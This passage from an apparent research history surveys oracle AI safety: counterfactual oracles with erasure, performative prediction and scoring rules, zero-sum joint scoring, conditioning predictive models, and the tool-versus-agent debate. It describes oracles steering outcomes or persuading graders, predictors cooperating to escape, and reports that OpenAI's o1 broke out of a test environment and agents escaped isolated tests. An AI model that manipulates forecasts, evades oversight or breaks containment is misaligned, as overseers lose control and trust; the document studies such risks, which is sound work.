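Armstrong awarded Dai the counterfactual prize for a group of entries rather than a single one. The best suggestions, such as Dai's proposal to predict the top posts on a research forum, had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Dai also suggested using the oracle to predict the articles in a future journal or newspaper, and to help a political candidate prepare for a debate. The oracle would predict the debate, the candidate would practise against the prediction, and the oracle would predict it again, until the candidate reliably won or an erasure happened.

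One of his entries nearly removes the distinction between an oracle and an agent. The oracle predicts what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and a machine carries out the recommendation, even if it is to ask the oracle more questions. Each answer might be harmless, but the whole system carries out plans in the world, faster than a committee could.

Dai's winning low-bandwidth entry, on crime, let the oracle choose any location on Earth and one of a few places to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. The police would search that place, and would search the suspect more thoroughly only if they found enough evidence. The oracle's reward would depend on how serious the crime was. Dai described the result as a "minimally intrusive police state", perhaps for preventing catastrophes. Another of his entries asked the oracle for the most serious bug in a program, and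 it would answer with a code location and a type of error from a list. Experts could easily check each suggestion, which makes this one of the most practical ideas in the contest.

The entries show that restricted oracles can still be useful, mostly by saving people work they could have done themselves. An oracle that predicts what researchers would have written in a year saves them that year, but its answer contains nothing they wouldn't have discovered. An entrant who wanted to predict the votes of a citizens' assembly conceded that this would yield nothing superhuman. Somebody also has to be ready to do the work whenever an answer is erased. If the work costs $1 million and one answer in a hundred is erased, each question costs $10,000 on average, which is cheap for a year of research but expensive for routine advice.

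In Hubinger's entry, which won $50, when the oracle's answer stayed hidden, a person would answer the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions. A language model would then compare the two answers. The person could break the smaller questions down in the same way, so in principle the system could handle problems too large for anyone to solve unaided.

The person who sets the correct answer has now read some of the oracle's other answers, and one commenter in *Contest* described how this could go wrong. The oracle answers every question with a persuasive argument for repeating that same argument. The person reads it in reply to a smaller question, is convinced, and writes it down as the answer to the larger one, so the oracle's answer to the larger question matches perfectly.

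Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only when its answers to a question and to all the smaller questions under it stayed hidden. With three smaller questions and a 1% chance of each answer being hidden, that would happen once in 100 million attempts. Dai pointed out that people would then have to answer all the questions themselves. If each question had ten smaller ones and the process went five levels down, that would mean answering 111,111 questions.

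Dai also found a flaw in his own proposals for predicting disasters and crimes. The oracle is rewarded only if the grader survives, so training gives it no reason to forecast a disaster that would destroy the grader. It could predict floods and burglaries very well and still give no warning of the catastrophes its makers feared most. Another participant suggested giving the oracle the reward for a correct warning immediately and adjusting it later if no attack came. Dai thought this might work for a system programmed to value its reward, but a trained oracle would still learn only from the occasions that it survived. He suggested a partial solution based on the fact that attacks sometimes fail. The oracle can learn to predict failed attacks, so a forecast of one could serve as a warning that a real attack was coming.

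## Scoring predictions that change the outcome, 2020 to 2024

The forum debates did not settle what a predictor would do if people published its forecasts and then graded them. From 2020, machine learning researchers studied this question mathematically. Most were thinking of credit scores or traffic forecasts, but their results also apply to superintelligent oracles.

Suppose the backers of a crowdfunding campaign follow a respected forecaster. If she announces a probability *p* that the campaign will reach its target, the chance that it does becomes 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

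Her expected squared error has two parts. If she announces *p* and the chance of success is then *q*, *q*(1 − *q*) measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and (*q* − *p*)² measures how far her forecast is from the true chance. Announcing 0.6 gives 0.24 + 0 = 0.24. Announcing 1 raises the chance to 0.8 and gives 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. A forecaster who wants the lowest error will therefore raise the chance from 0.6 to 0.8 by calling success certain, even though the campaign still has a one in five chance of failing. For any *p* the two parts add up to 0.3 − 0.1*p*, so the error keeps falling as the forecast rises, even past the accurate forecast of 0.6.

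Erasure removes the oracle's incentive to exaggerate by hiding the graded answers from readers. If the campaign has a 0.5 chance when nobody announces anything, a counterfactual oracle reports 0.5. Backers who read that raise the chance to 0.55, so the published answer is slightly too low.

### Stable and optimal predictions

The two candidates, 0.6 and 1, got their technical names in a 2020 paper that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner wrote with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic. It also introduced the term "performative prediction". Write L(*p*, *q*) for the expected loss, or penalty, of forecast *p* when the true chance is *q*, and *q*(*p*) for the chance that results from announcing *p*. A forecast *p* is

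- performatively optimal if no other forecast *p′* has L(*p′*, *q*(*p′*)) lower than L(*p*, *q*(*p*));
- performatively stable if no other forecast *p′* has L(*p′*, *q*(*p*)) lower than L(*p*, *q*(*p*)).

The first comparison lets the world change with the forecast, while the second keeps the world as *p* has made it and tests whether another forecast would fit it better. In the campaign example, a forecast of 1 is optimal and a forecast of 0.6 is stable. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, where only reporting one's true belief gets the best expected score, a forecast is stable exactly when it is self-consistent.

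Companies often deal with a changing world by retraining, which means publishing a model's forecasts, collecting the outcomes and fitting the model again. A forecaster who first announces 0 sees campaigns succeed 30% of the time, so she announces 0.3 next. The success rate then rises to 0.45. If she keeps announcing the latest rate, it rises to 0.525 and then 0.5625, and each round halves the distance to 0.6.

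Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the world, or how far outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model. γ is the loss curve's minimum upward curvature, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the forecast or the outcome changes. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the sensitivity must be below 1. In the campaign example it is 0.5. When the condition fails, retraining may never settle. Suppose an event never happens if the forecast is at least 0.5 and always happens otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable forecast exists.

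A lender that wants fewer bad predictions has reason to prefer the optimal forecast to the stable one. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed that stable models can be far from optimal and developed ways to minimise the loss directly, including the part that comes from changing the world. The optimal forecast is the one that steers the outcome, so although the new field had given oracle researchers the right vocabulary, part of it was working towards what they wanted to prevent.

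Unlike erasure, retraining to a stable point gives users every answer, and the final answer is correct when they read it. But the question has to come up many times, readers have to keep reacting in the same way, and the early, incorrect forecasts still influence people. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, relaxed the convergence condition by also using data from earlier rounds of retraining. Even so, retraining doesn't help with a question that people ask only once, such as whether a particular manufacturer will go bankrupt in the spring.

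### Which training methods learn to steer

Demski's parable had suggested that some training methods would favour steering and others wouldn't. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with very small systems. In their terms, an incentive exists when steering would improve the score, and a training method reveals it when the system learns to act on it. An incentive can therefore stay hidden until an engineer changes the training method.

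Their first test asked a system to predict two random numbers, each averaging 0, so the best forecast for both was 0. But if the system predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stopped varying in the next round and became easy to predict. The system could therefore accept a worse score now for a better one later. Systems trained with ordinary gradient descent almost never did this. The researchers then added population-based training, which periodically replaced the worst 20% of a group of systems with copies from the best 20%. Large groups often learned to make the worse forecast, although the measure of error hadn't changed.

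The second test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a system played against its past self. Cooperating lost the system half a point immediately and gained it a whole point in the next round. The researchers set the value of future rewards to zero, so the system should have been myopic and never cooperated. A basic reinforcement learning method passed, but adding population-based training again caused many failures.

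Q-learning, a common method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, failed in three of five runs without any population. It kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though the game had only two moves and the value of future rewards was set to zero. Because it usually repeated its last action, it mostly cooperated in rounds that followed cooperation, and those rounds brought higher rewards. It then credited its current action with a benefit that came from the previous one. Some LessWrong participants had expected most ordinary algorithms to respect the boundary between episodes, and this result counts against that expectation.

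Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each system between several copies of its environment so that another system gets the benefit of any steering. It brought both tests close to normal, although some small groups still cooperated up to 20% of the time. The remedy didn't work in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender, where articles changed readers' interests and drove some readers away. Population-based training made that recommender accurate sooner but also shifted its audience further.

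Context swapping needs several copies of the world, which nobody has for a national economy. Erasure needs only one, but these experiments also expose a gap in it. Hiding Wednesday's answer stops it from affecting Wednesday's grade, but Tuesday's published answer can still make Wednesday's hidden question easier. A myopic oracle would ignore this effect, but a method that compares systems over many episodes could favour those whose published answers make the world more predictable.

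### What a better scoring rule can do

Replacing squared error with the logarithmic rule, another proper scoring rule, still does not make 0.6 the best report in the campaign example. The logarithmic rule, which is used to train language models, scores a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its penalty for false certainty has no limit, so a score-maximiser would no longer announce 1. It would announce about 0.82, which makes the true chance about 0.71. That report is closer to honest, but it is still a misreport and still steers the outcome.

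Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that this is a general problem. For every strictly proper rule, there are cases where exactly one report is self-consistent but another scores better. They also showed that if the world's response to forecasts is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth range of possibilities, the best-scoring report is almost never self-consistent, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.

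For squared error and a yes-or-no event, the misreport is at most the strength of the forecast's influence multiplied by the distance between the report and 0.5. In the campaign example, this limit is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the actual misreport is 0.2. The distance between the report and the self-consistent answer is limited to 0.5 and is actually 0.4. If the influence were ten times weaker, the limit on the misreport would be 0.025, which might be tolerable for many purposes. In simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen responses, the distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.10.

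For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small. A score-maximiser exaggerates until the added penalty for being wrong outweighs the added benefit of a more predictable world. In Armstrong's method for constructing scoring rules, the benefit depends on how steeply the curve *g* rises, and the penalty on how sharply it bends. For the curve g(*p*) = e^(50*p*), the bend is always 50 times the slope, so the misreport in the campaign example is 0.5/50 = 0.01. The best report is 0.62, and the true chance is 0.61.

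The drawback of this rule is that it penalizes errors very unevenly. A small error loses about 4,000 times as many points when the true chance is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Cutting the misreport to 0.001 would require a ratio above 10³⁶. A system trained this way might learn almost nothing about events with a chance near one-half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that limits misreporting this tightly has the same defect. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had found a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in yes-or-no questions, but in a model that also includes audits.

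With three or more outcomes, even the uneven rules fail, because no proper scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small misreports if the designer knows only a limit on how strongly forecasts influence events. This flaw is inherent in oracles that choose whichever forecast will score best once published, so more computing power or a more secure grader wouldn't remove it. A counterfactual oracle avoids it, and its designer doesn't need to know how strongly readers react.

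Oesterheld and colleagues also formalized the reply made by Demski's engineer. Under suitable conditions, retraining and gradient descent lead to a self-consistent answer without erasure. They noted that earlier work on oracles had mostly tried to remove a forecast's influence, for instance with counterfactual worlds. They instead asked whether an oracle could be honest despite its influence, and much of the later research followed them.

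### Competing predictors

One way to stop a forecast from changing its own target is to ask for a separate forecast for each way people might respond. The campaign's organiser could ask for the chance of success if she launches in spring and the chance if she launches in autumn. Her choice of season is then part of each question. But she will use the answers to choose the season, which gives the predictor a new way to influence the outcome.

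Suppose an organiser will launch in whichever season a predictor rates higher, and the true chances of success are 0.5 in spring and 0.25 in autumn. An honest predictor leads her to launch in spring and has an expected squared error of 0.25. If it instead gives spring only 0.2 and forecasts autumn accurately, she launches in autumn, its expected error falls to 0.1875, and the false spring forecast is never tested. The economists' version of this problem dates from 2010, when Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that, with one predictor and an organiser who always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent it.

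*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gets around this result by using at least two predictors and scoring each on its accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. An easily predicted autumn launch would help all the predictors equally, so none gains by bringing it about.

The organiser also needs a rule for disagreements, and using the more favourable forecast for each option works. If one predictor reports 0.2 for spring and its honest rival reports 0.5, she launches in spring. The dishonest predictor's expected error is 0.34 and its rival's is 0.25, so it scores −0.09. If it instead reports 0.9 for autumn, she launches in autumn and it scores about −0.42. Hudson proved that whenever no predictor can gain by changing its report, the organiser chooses the best option and every predictor reports honestly on it. He also proved that, among rules that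 treat outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones achieve this, so the right incentive is unlikely to arise by accident.

The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities and that the list of options includes everything a forecast could change. In Hudson's example, a professor asks about restaurants but not dishes, so a predictor can still influence what she orders. More detailed lists solve this, and the number of comparisons grows slowly with the number of options, reaching about 20 for a million options. Forecasts for options that nobody chooses may still be inaccurate, unless the organiser sometimes chooses at random among the options she finds acceptable.

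Hudson's theorems don't cover a single public announcement, but the same cancellation works in the campaign example. Let two forecasters announce *a* and *b*, and let backers react to the average. The first forecaster's expected score is

(*a* − *b*)(0.6 − 0.5(*a* + *b*))

which is highest at *a* = 0.6, whatever *b* is. Competition therefore produces the self-consistent answer here. For the manufacturer with two accurate forecasts, though, both predictors score zero if they both say 30% and zero if they both say 90%, so competition doesn't settle which one they announce.

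Unlike erasure, competition lets people read every answer, and its forecasts describe the world in which they do. The presence of other oracles is a weakness of the counterfactual design, but competition uses it to keep each oracle honest. However, competition only removes incentives that come from the score. If both predictors would be rewarded for escaping, as Armstrong pessimistically assumed, they could still cooperate to get out, and zero-sum scoring would not stop them.

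The evidence from training is encouraging but slight. Hudson used an artificial problem with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the training procedure see how forecasts affected the choice. Systems trained without competition became very accurate about whichever action was chosen but less accurate about the rest, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and the user's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also largely removed manipulation that a system had already learned. In the discussion under *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a reader asked whether competing systems might try to make the world less predictable. Hudson replied that this would hurt them all equally, so it would also cancel out. He acknowledged that a system might learn to avoid manipulation only in the situations it was trained on, though he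 thought this somewhat unlikely.

### Taking predictability out of the score

Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) wrote the most direct follow-up, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They proved that attaching conditions to forecasts doesn't, in general, make ordinary scoring rules reward honesty, because a predictor may still score better by giving a false forecast that leads to an easier question. They also offered two solutions for a single predictor.

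The simpler approach is to reward the predictor according to how well things turn out for the user, plus a small bonus for accuracy. This gives the predictor and the user the same aim, but somebody has to write that aim down, and oracles were attractive partly because they seemed to avoid this. The user also has to act on the forecasts in a known way, and the bonus has to be smaller than the difference in value between any two options.

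The other solution is to subtract the unpredictable part of the error, *q*(1 − *q*). In the campaign example, this leaves an error of 0 for announcing 0.6 and 0.04 for announcing 1, so the honest answer scores better. The grader doesn't know *q*, but can use repeated outcomes under the same forecast to estimate what to subtract. Two outcomes are enough in principle, because the estimate is noisy but right on average. This would be easy for someone forecasting thousands of similar campaigns, but impossible for someone forecasting one election. Erasure works even for a single event, if the forecast stays hidden.

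This method gives every self-consistent answer the same perfect expected score, so it also gives the oracle no basis for choosing between 30% and 90% for the manufacturer. A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), gives that choice to a separate component that follows audited criteria. Another, by Heitzig, proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of choosing one.

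## Deep learning, language models and the turn to agents

All these scoring schemes require a trainable system. By the late 2010s the most capable AI systems came from deep learning, in which engineers use gradient descent to train neural networks with many layers. A network that sorts photographs into a thousand fixed categories already works like a low-bandwidth oracle, because it picks each answer from a list that people wrote in advance. Interest in that design therefore can't have faded because deep learning offered no way to build it. The counterfactual oracle looks more exotic, with its hidden answers and random draws, but Paul Christiano had arrived at something very similar by thinking about ordinary machine learning.

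### One decision in 100,000

In *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano began with machines that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. Such a machine can run unsupervised, do what a person tells it, or act on its own while a person watches and can override it. He proposed another option, in which the machine consults a person very rarely but always does what it predicts the person would have told it to do.

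Another version of the essay, *Human in the counterfactual loop*, describes the mechanism. Whenever the machine needs guidance, it tosses a biased coin that comes up heads perhaps 0.001% of the time. If the coin comes up heads, a person receives the relevant context and gives feedback, possibly long after the decision; otherwise the machine consults nobody. Either way, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if the coin came up heads. A machine that made a million decisions a day would consult somebody about ten times a day.

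Supervisors who are needed so rarely can think for as long as they like, and Christiano even imagined a whole democracy taking their place. If the machine predicts people well, any failure comes either from a wrong prediction or from something that real supervision would also have missed. He admitted that every form of oversight depends on the machine's cooperation, and that this one adds a new part that can fail. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 web page *Counterfactual Human Oversight* records an earlier $50,000 grant for him to study the idea at the University of California, Berkeley.

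Christiano acknowledged that counterfactual oversight "looks superficially kind of weird", and in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* he tried to show that it wasn't. Engineers normally label examples with the right answers, train a system on them and deploy it. The system can then fail because the world has changed since training, or because it learned a pattern that held only in the training examples. A fraud detector might learn that large purchases at night are suspicious, and then fail when shopping habits change. Engineers usually address this by continuing to collect examples during deployment and making them as similar as possible to the real cases.

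Counterfactual oversight applies both remedies in their most extreme form. The system trains continuously on a random subset of the real cases, and the random draw comes after the system has answered. Christiano thought this was usually "overkill", and he would have been surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographically secure random number generator to choose their examples. He valued the extreme version because it showed that people could fall back on a solution with fairly little overhead if the ordinary remedies stopped working for very powerful systems.

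In September 2019 Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* likewise treated Armstrong's erasures as the random selection of training episodes. Dai spelled out that whoever labels the answers can read the question but mustn't be influenced by the oracle's answer, a condition engineers usually take for granted. He warned that the oracle might perform very badly while adjusting to a changed world.

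Armstrong's scheme hides the machine's answer in the graded rounds, but Christiano's may not, and this difference matters a lot for safety. If a supervisor reads only a description of the situation and writes down what the machine should do, nothing the machine proposed in that round can influence her. But if she rates a plan that the machine has written, a persuasive plan will get a better rating. Christiano described the learner as "trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly", which seems to allow her to rate the machine's own plans. The random draw makes the graded rounds representative of the rest, and hiding the answer removes the incentive to influence the label, but a developer can easily adopt one without the other.

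A team could have built a counterfactual oracle from standard training software by adding a random draw to select some answers and a rule that nobody reads a selected answer until the software has graded it. Nobody seems to have done this at scale. The trained example in the literature is still Armstrong's small network, which used an imaginary economy.

### A million questions for ten thousand grades

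One reason may be the cost. With erasure at 1%, an oracle needs a million questions to get 10,000 grades. At Christiano's 0.001%, it needs a billion. A search engine easily handles that many, but grading the best ideas from Armstrong's contest meant having people do the work. At $1 million each, 10,000 grades would cost $10 billion.

Distant forecasts are also slow to grade. If erasure hides a five-year forecast made in 2026, the grade arrives in 2031, and any correction the oracle learns from it is tested on another five-year forecast only in 2036. Asking more questions at once produces more grades but doesn't make them arrive sooner.

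The operators could ask fewer questions by starting with a high erasure rate and lowering it later, because the oracle's best answer doesn't depend on the rate. If they hid half the answers at first, they would need only 20,000 questions to get 10,000 grades, but this would not help with the five-year forecast.

Michaël Trazzi pointed out another difficulty in *Problems with counterfactual oracles*. The zero rewards for answers that somebody reads go into the oracle's history along with the real grades. If there are enough zeros, the oracle might never learn the right thing.

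The manufacturer with the loan shows how this could happen. Suppose the grader uses negative squared error, where zero is a perfect score, and the oracle tracks each forecast's average reward. When erasure hides the answer, the honest forecast of 30% earns −0.21 on average and a forecast of 90% earns −0.57. If the oracle also records 99 zeros for every real grade, these averages shrink to −0.0021 and −0.0057. Worse, a forecast that the oracle has tried 50 times has about a 60% chance of never having been hidden. Its average is then exactly zero, which is higher than that of any forecast that has been graded.

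Dai replied that the learning step could be skipped in those episodes. Trazzi agreed that this would work. From talking to Armstrong, he had the impression that Armstrong considered a zero reward equivalent to skipping, or at worst a cause of slower learning. Whether it is equivalent depends on the training method. The simplest kind of reinforcement learning multiplies each adjustment by the reward, so a zero changes nothing. With a method that keeps averages, or compares each reward with a typical one, a zero can still affect what is learned. Armstrong's own simulation avoided the problem because its network learned only from the hidden episodes.

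Dai also suggested training the oracle on past data until it was useful, and relying on erasures only to keep it up to date. Trazzi thought a system trained first and deployed afterwards "isn't really original". Dai more or less agreed, but made an exception for the rule that nobody sees an answer the oracle will learn from until the episode is over.

Another participant in the thread thought zero rewards and shutdowns were "over-engineering". He proposed instead collecting records of random predictions, what happened afterwards and how accurate each prediction was, with a random draw deciding whether anybody read each prediction. A system that learned a good model from these records could work out how a prediction would score if the world carried on as it does after a blank answer. Like Holtman's planning world, this design avoids most of the erasures by relying on the learned model.

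A counterfactual oracle can be trained despite these difficulties, but training is slow and resource-intensive for exactly the questions people most wanted to ask. An ordinary network trained on old data needs no extra time or resources.

### Learning from text that already exists

Scoring a language model's predictions during pretraining, the first stage of training, takes almost no human work because the text itself contains the answers. The network reads the beginning of a passage and gives a probability to each word or piece of a word that might come next. The training software checks what came next, calculates a penalty with the logarithmic scoring rule, and adjusts the network. It repeats this for an enormous amount of text.

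People wrote the training text before the network predicted it, and nobody reads the predictions during training, so every episode is in effect an erasure. If an old news article says that a manufacturer went bankrupt, the network can't have caused the bankruptcy by predicting it. Pretraining therefore provides the supervised training and independent labels that Dai asked for, with a grader that applies one simple formula. It lacks Dai's random selection, because the questions people ask after deployment never get this kind of grade, so Christiano's guarantee that graded and ungraded questions are alike no longer holds.

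This matters because old text doesn't reveal how the network will treat its own influence. *underspecification of oracle ai* considers an oracle trained on historical data and notes that several policies would fit the data equally well. One would forecast the actual world, including reactions to the forecast, and another would forecast a counterfactual world. In Armstrong's toy economy, a network trained on years when nobody published forecasts would learn that a company makes 6. Once people start reading its forecasts, the network might continue to say 6, or it might allow for their reactions and say 10.5, and its training record would have been perfect in either case.

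The protection also weakens when a company trains its next model on newer text. By then people have asked the first model questions, acted on the answers and written about the results. In Armstrong's toy economy, news reports would include the profit that the first model's forecast had helped to produce, and the second model would learn that figure and forecast it. The series would climb from 6 towards the self-consistent 10.5, even though each model had learned only from finished text that its own predictions couldn't change. Perdomo and colleagues had studied this retraining process, which here has a year or so between rounds.

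The effect resembles the one that made erasure fail when two firms ran separate oracles and each oracle learned from the other's published answers. It doesn't require any model to care about its successors. A developer could reduce it by removing model-influenced text from the training data, but couldn't tell from a news report about a bankruptcy which forecasts the creditors had read. LawZero later proposed a training method meant to exclude all such signals.

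### Asking for a different world

Evan Hubinger, who had doubted that training would produce a safe counterfactual oracle, was more hopeful about language models. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), he, Jermyn and colleagues asked what people could safely do with a very capable model if it really was just a predictor. Two of his co-authors, Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson, also worked on scoring rules for forecasts that change the outcome.

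Hubinger and colleagues began with a model that predicts what a security camera will show. If a thief is going to steal a diamond and put up a screen that hides the theft from the camera, the model can correctly predict a picture of the diamond in its vault. Anyone who chose plans by looking at predicted pictures could therefore end up with a world that only looked good on camera. The researchers looked for uses of predictive models other than planning.

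"Conditioning Predictive Models" treats the whole procedure that turns events into training text as a language model's camera, including the people who write the text and the software that collects and filters it. A prompt works like an observation. The model infers what sort of world would contain that text and predicts what else would be in it. Information about later events can change what a predictor infers about earlier ones. For example, if somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was almost certainly there yesterday.

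Users can therefore ask about a counterfactual world by describing evidence of it. They might show the model the start of a research project and ask for the results a year later, which would require it to predict the work in between. Dai's winning contest entry had used an oracle in much the same way. Armstrong's oracle is occasionally graded on real cases in which nobody read its answer, but a prompt can describe a world that never happens, so nobody can check the model's prediction.

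A small demonstration with GPT-3.5 shows how much a language model's output depends on the description in its prompt. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When the researchers put "ARC Technical Report", the name of a respected research group's series, before the title, it wrote a report that claimed to present a solution, but the text was still very general. They noted that this was a prediction of a document claiming to solve the problem, which needn't be the model's best attempt at solving it. A model might also predict fiction or an April Fools' joke. The researchers suggested adding more evidence to the prompt, such as reviews from other sources, or labelling all the training text with its date and web address.

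Asking for work from the future is harder. GPT-3.5 seemed to write as somebody in the present pretending to be in the future. An earlier version often judged newspaper articles to be fake when the researchers dated them after 2022, even if it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. But its judgments were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues concluded only tentatively that the model treated text about the future as fiction, and thought developers could probably fix this by training on text in chronological order.

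A model that predicts the future may also reproduce messages written by a hostile AI, the problem cousin_it had raised in the contest. Restricting the model to the present doesn't remove this risk. A complete solution to a very hard problem is unlikely to appear today, so a model that sees evidence of one might infer that something strange has happened, such as a superintelligence writing it. The researchers recommended predicting people who do complex work in a world without AI. They considered it "highly unsafe" to ask a model to predict itself or another AI, although a chatbot makes such a prediction when it continues a conversation after the label "AI".

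They were optimistic because they thought prediction is a simple goal, so training is more likely to produce a model that really has it. They called conditioning the "safest known way of eliciting human-level and slightly superhuman capabilities" from language models. But this depends on the model being a predictor, and they listed several other things it might be, including a loose collection of rules of thumb and an agent pretending to predict. They also assumed that the model is myopic. They were least sure that their account fitted models further trained on human feedback, which companies were already selling.

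### Rewarding answers for their effects

In training on human feedback, people read and rate a model's answers, and the training software adjusts the model towards answers that get high ratings. An answer therefore gets its reward partly for its effect on the reader. If the manufacturer's treasurer asks whether the bank will renew the loan, a reassuring answer may get a higher rating than a careful one. Dai had warned of this danger in the thread under Trazzi's post.

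Erasure can't fix this, because a rater can't rate an answer she hasn't read. A company can keep the protection by having people answer the same questions without seeing the model's answers, then training the model to predict what they wrote. Companies do use this kind of training, but it teaches the model to write what people would have written, while ratings can reward an answer that none of the raters could have produced.

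Training on the results of tasks goes further. A model might earn a reward when a program it writes passes a set of tests, or when a trip it tries to book is successfully booked. The reward then depends entirely on what the model's output caused. In the DeepMind diagrams, this restores the chain of arrows from the answer to the world and from the world to the reward. Hiding the output would be pointless because the task would not get done.

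*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The site accompanies a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, so it isn't a neutral source, but one would expect this behaviour from a system rewarded in training for completing tasks. The behaviour is also much closer to what critics of oracles feared than anything pretraining rewards.

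Hubinger and colleagues thought the change might be less complete than this suggests, but left the question open. Developers often add a penalty that keeps the retrained model close to the original predictor. A model trained this way might still be predicting text, but from a world where people would rate that text highly. That seems more plausible for a light adjustment to a chatbot's style than for a system that spent much of its training completing tasks.

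### Why tools lose to agents

Instead of adding this training, companies could have sold predictors and left the decisions to people, as Karnofsky had expected in 2012. The best-known argument that they wouldn't is the writer Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which holds that agents will be more intelligent than tools and more successful commercially.

The commercial argument for agents is that people want results. A driver would rather be taken to the destination than given good directions, and an investor would rather have the profit than advice on what to buy. People are also slow. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the software can make the system more than twice as fast, and a rival without a supervisor will win. The human contribution may even become harmful as the machine improves. In a form of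 chess where people and computers play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, the people mainly chose among the computer's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as clicking the wrong square.

On intelligence, Gwern argues that a system learns better when it can choose what to do. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves. It then improved from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, because it could explore positions absent from the human games. A robot arm that learned only from recordings of random movements might never see a successful grip, whereas one that tried its best guess could improve on that guess. Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool, since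 it can choose not to act when acting wouldn't help.

This half of the essay is a weaker argument against oracles than it first appears. Many of the "actions" it lists take place inside the computer, such as choosing which part of an image to examine closely, how long to work on a problem or which examples to study next. An oracle could do all of that and still affect the world only through its answers. The proof also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it doesn't address safety. A system that forecasts company profits doesn't need to act, though the robot arm does. Language models also made a lot of progress by predicting existing text. Gwern later noted how well GPT-3, an early large language model, could imitate agents after learning only to predict.

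The commercial argument has held up better. Gwern cites YouTube, which moved from predicting the next video a viewer would watch to choosing videos by reinforcement learning. *Aren't AIs just tools?* likewise says that companies are trying to build agents because it makes business sense and their users want them. In his talk *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman predicted that if AI outperformed people at nearly all jobs, there would be strong economic incentives to let it run whole companies. Such companies could make decisions faster than rivals with human managers, and he thought armies and governments might face the same pressure.

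AI agents existed by 2026, and some had already escaped from tests that were supposed to be isolated. RAND, a policy research organisation, still considers restricting AI to tools worth analysing. It compares the economics of a "Tool World", in which AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", in which AI does tasks at least as well as people and can copy itself. Both scenarios are deliberately extreme, so they don't indicate which way the economy is going.

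Armstrong himself had given a reason to doubt that tool AIs would remain tools. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines an owner asking a tool AI for the best plan within the owner's means. The owner's most powerful resource is probably the AI itself, so the best plan may well be one that the AI carries out. An owner who follows that advice could end up with an agent without intending to build one.

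Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Gwern in August 2019 with *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research*. He argued that weak oracles could help build stronger ones, and he thought the commercial pressure towards agents was a reason to stop at oracles. A rogue employee can make a safe agent dangerous by removing a few restrictions, while turning an oracle into an agent should take somewhat more work. A limit on agents is also hard to write down, because nobody knows how small an agent's effects must be to count as safe. Byrnes proposed a rule that an outside inspector might be able to check: "AGIs are not allowed to do anything except output pixels onto a screen." AGI here means an AI with general, roughly human-level abilities.

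He said that the rule wouldn't be easy to enforce, only easier than the alternatives, and that he was assuming somebody had already worked out how to make an oracle honest. He also mentioned the argument that oracles need only last until new ideas about AI replace the present ones. He disliked this argument and called it a "cop-out", but admitted that it had some merit.

Most of the replies were about whether the line could be maintained. One commenter observed that keeping people in the loop may make little difference if they approve everything. A government or company that had gained from each upgrade to its systems would insist that the next one was harmless too, especially if a competitor was about to make it. Another commenter asked about a voice assistant that could both report the weather and call an ambulance, and Byrnes answered that it would be an agent. By that standard, a chatbot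 stops being an oracle as soon as its maker lets it send one email. A popular product probably wouldn't survive long under such a rule unless the law applied it to everyone.

Byrnes's rule might have made sense as a treaty, but a single company following it would have had to make a large commercial sacrifice. His post now carries a note from 2022 that it is "certainly not reflective of my current thinking".

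### How far interest fell

The number of posts under LessWrong's tag for oracle AI is a rough measure of attention to the subject. The raw counts are misleading because many of the older posts are about "reflective oracles", a mathematical device for studying agents that reason about one another. The last column excludes posts whose titles show they are about these mathematical oracles, and counts duplicates once.

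| Year | Tagged posts | On oracle AI, judging by title |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 14 | 5 |
| 2016 | 2 | 2 |
| 2017 | 6 | 0 |
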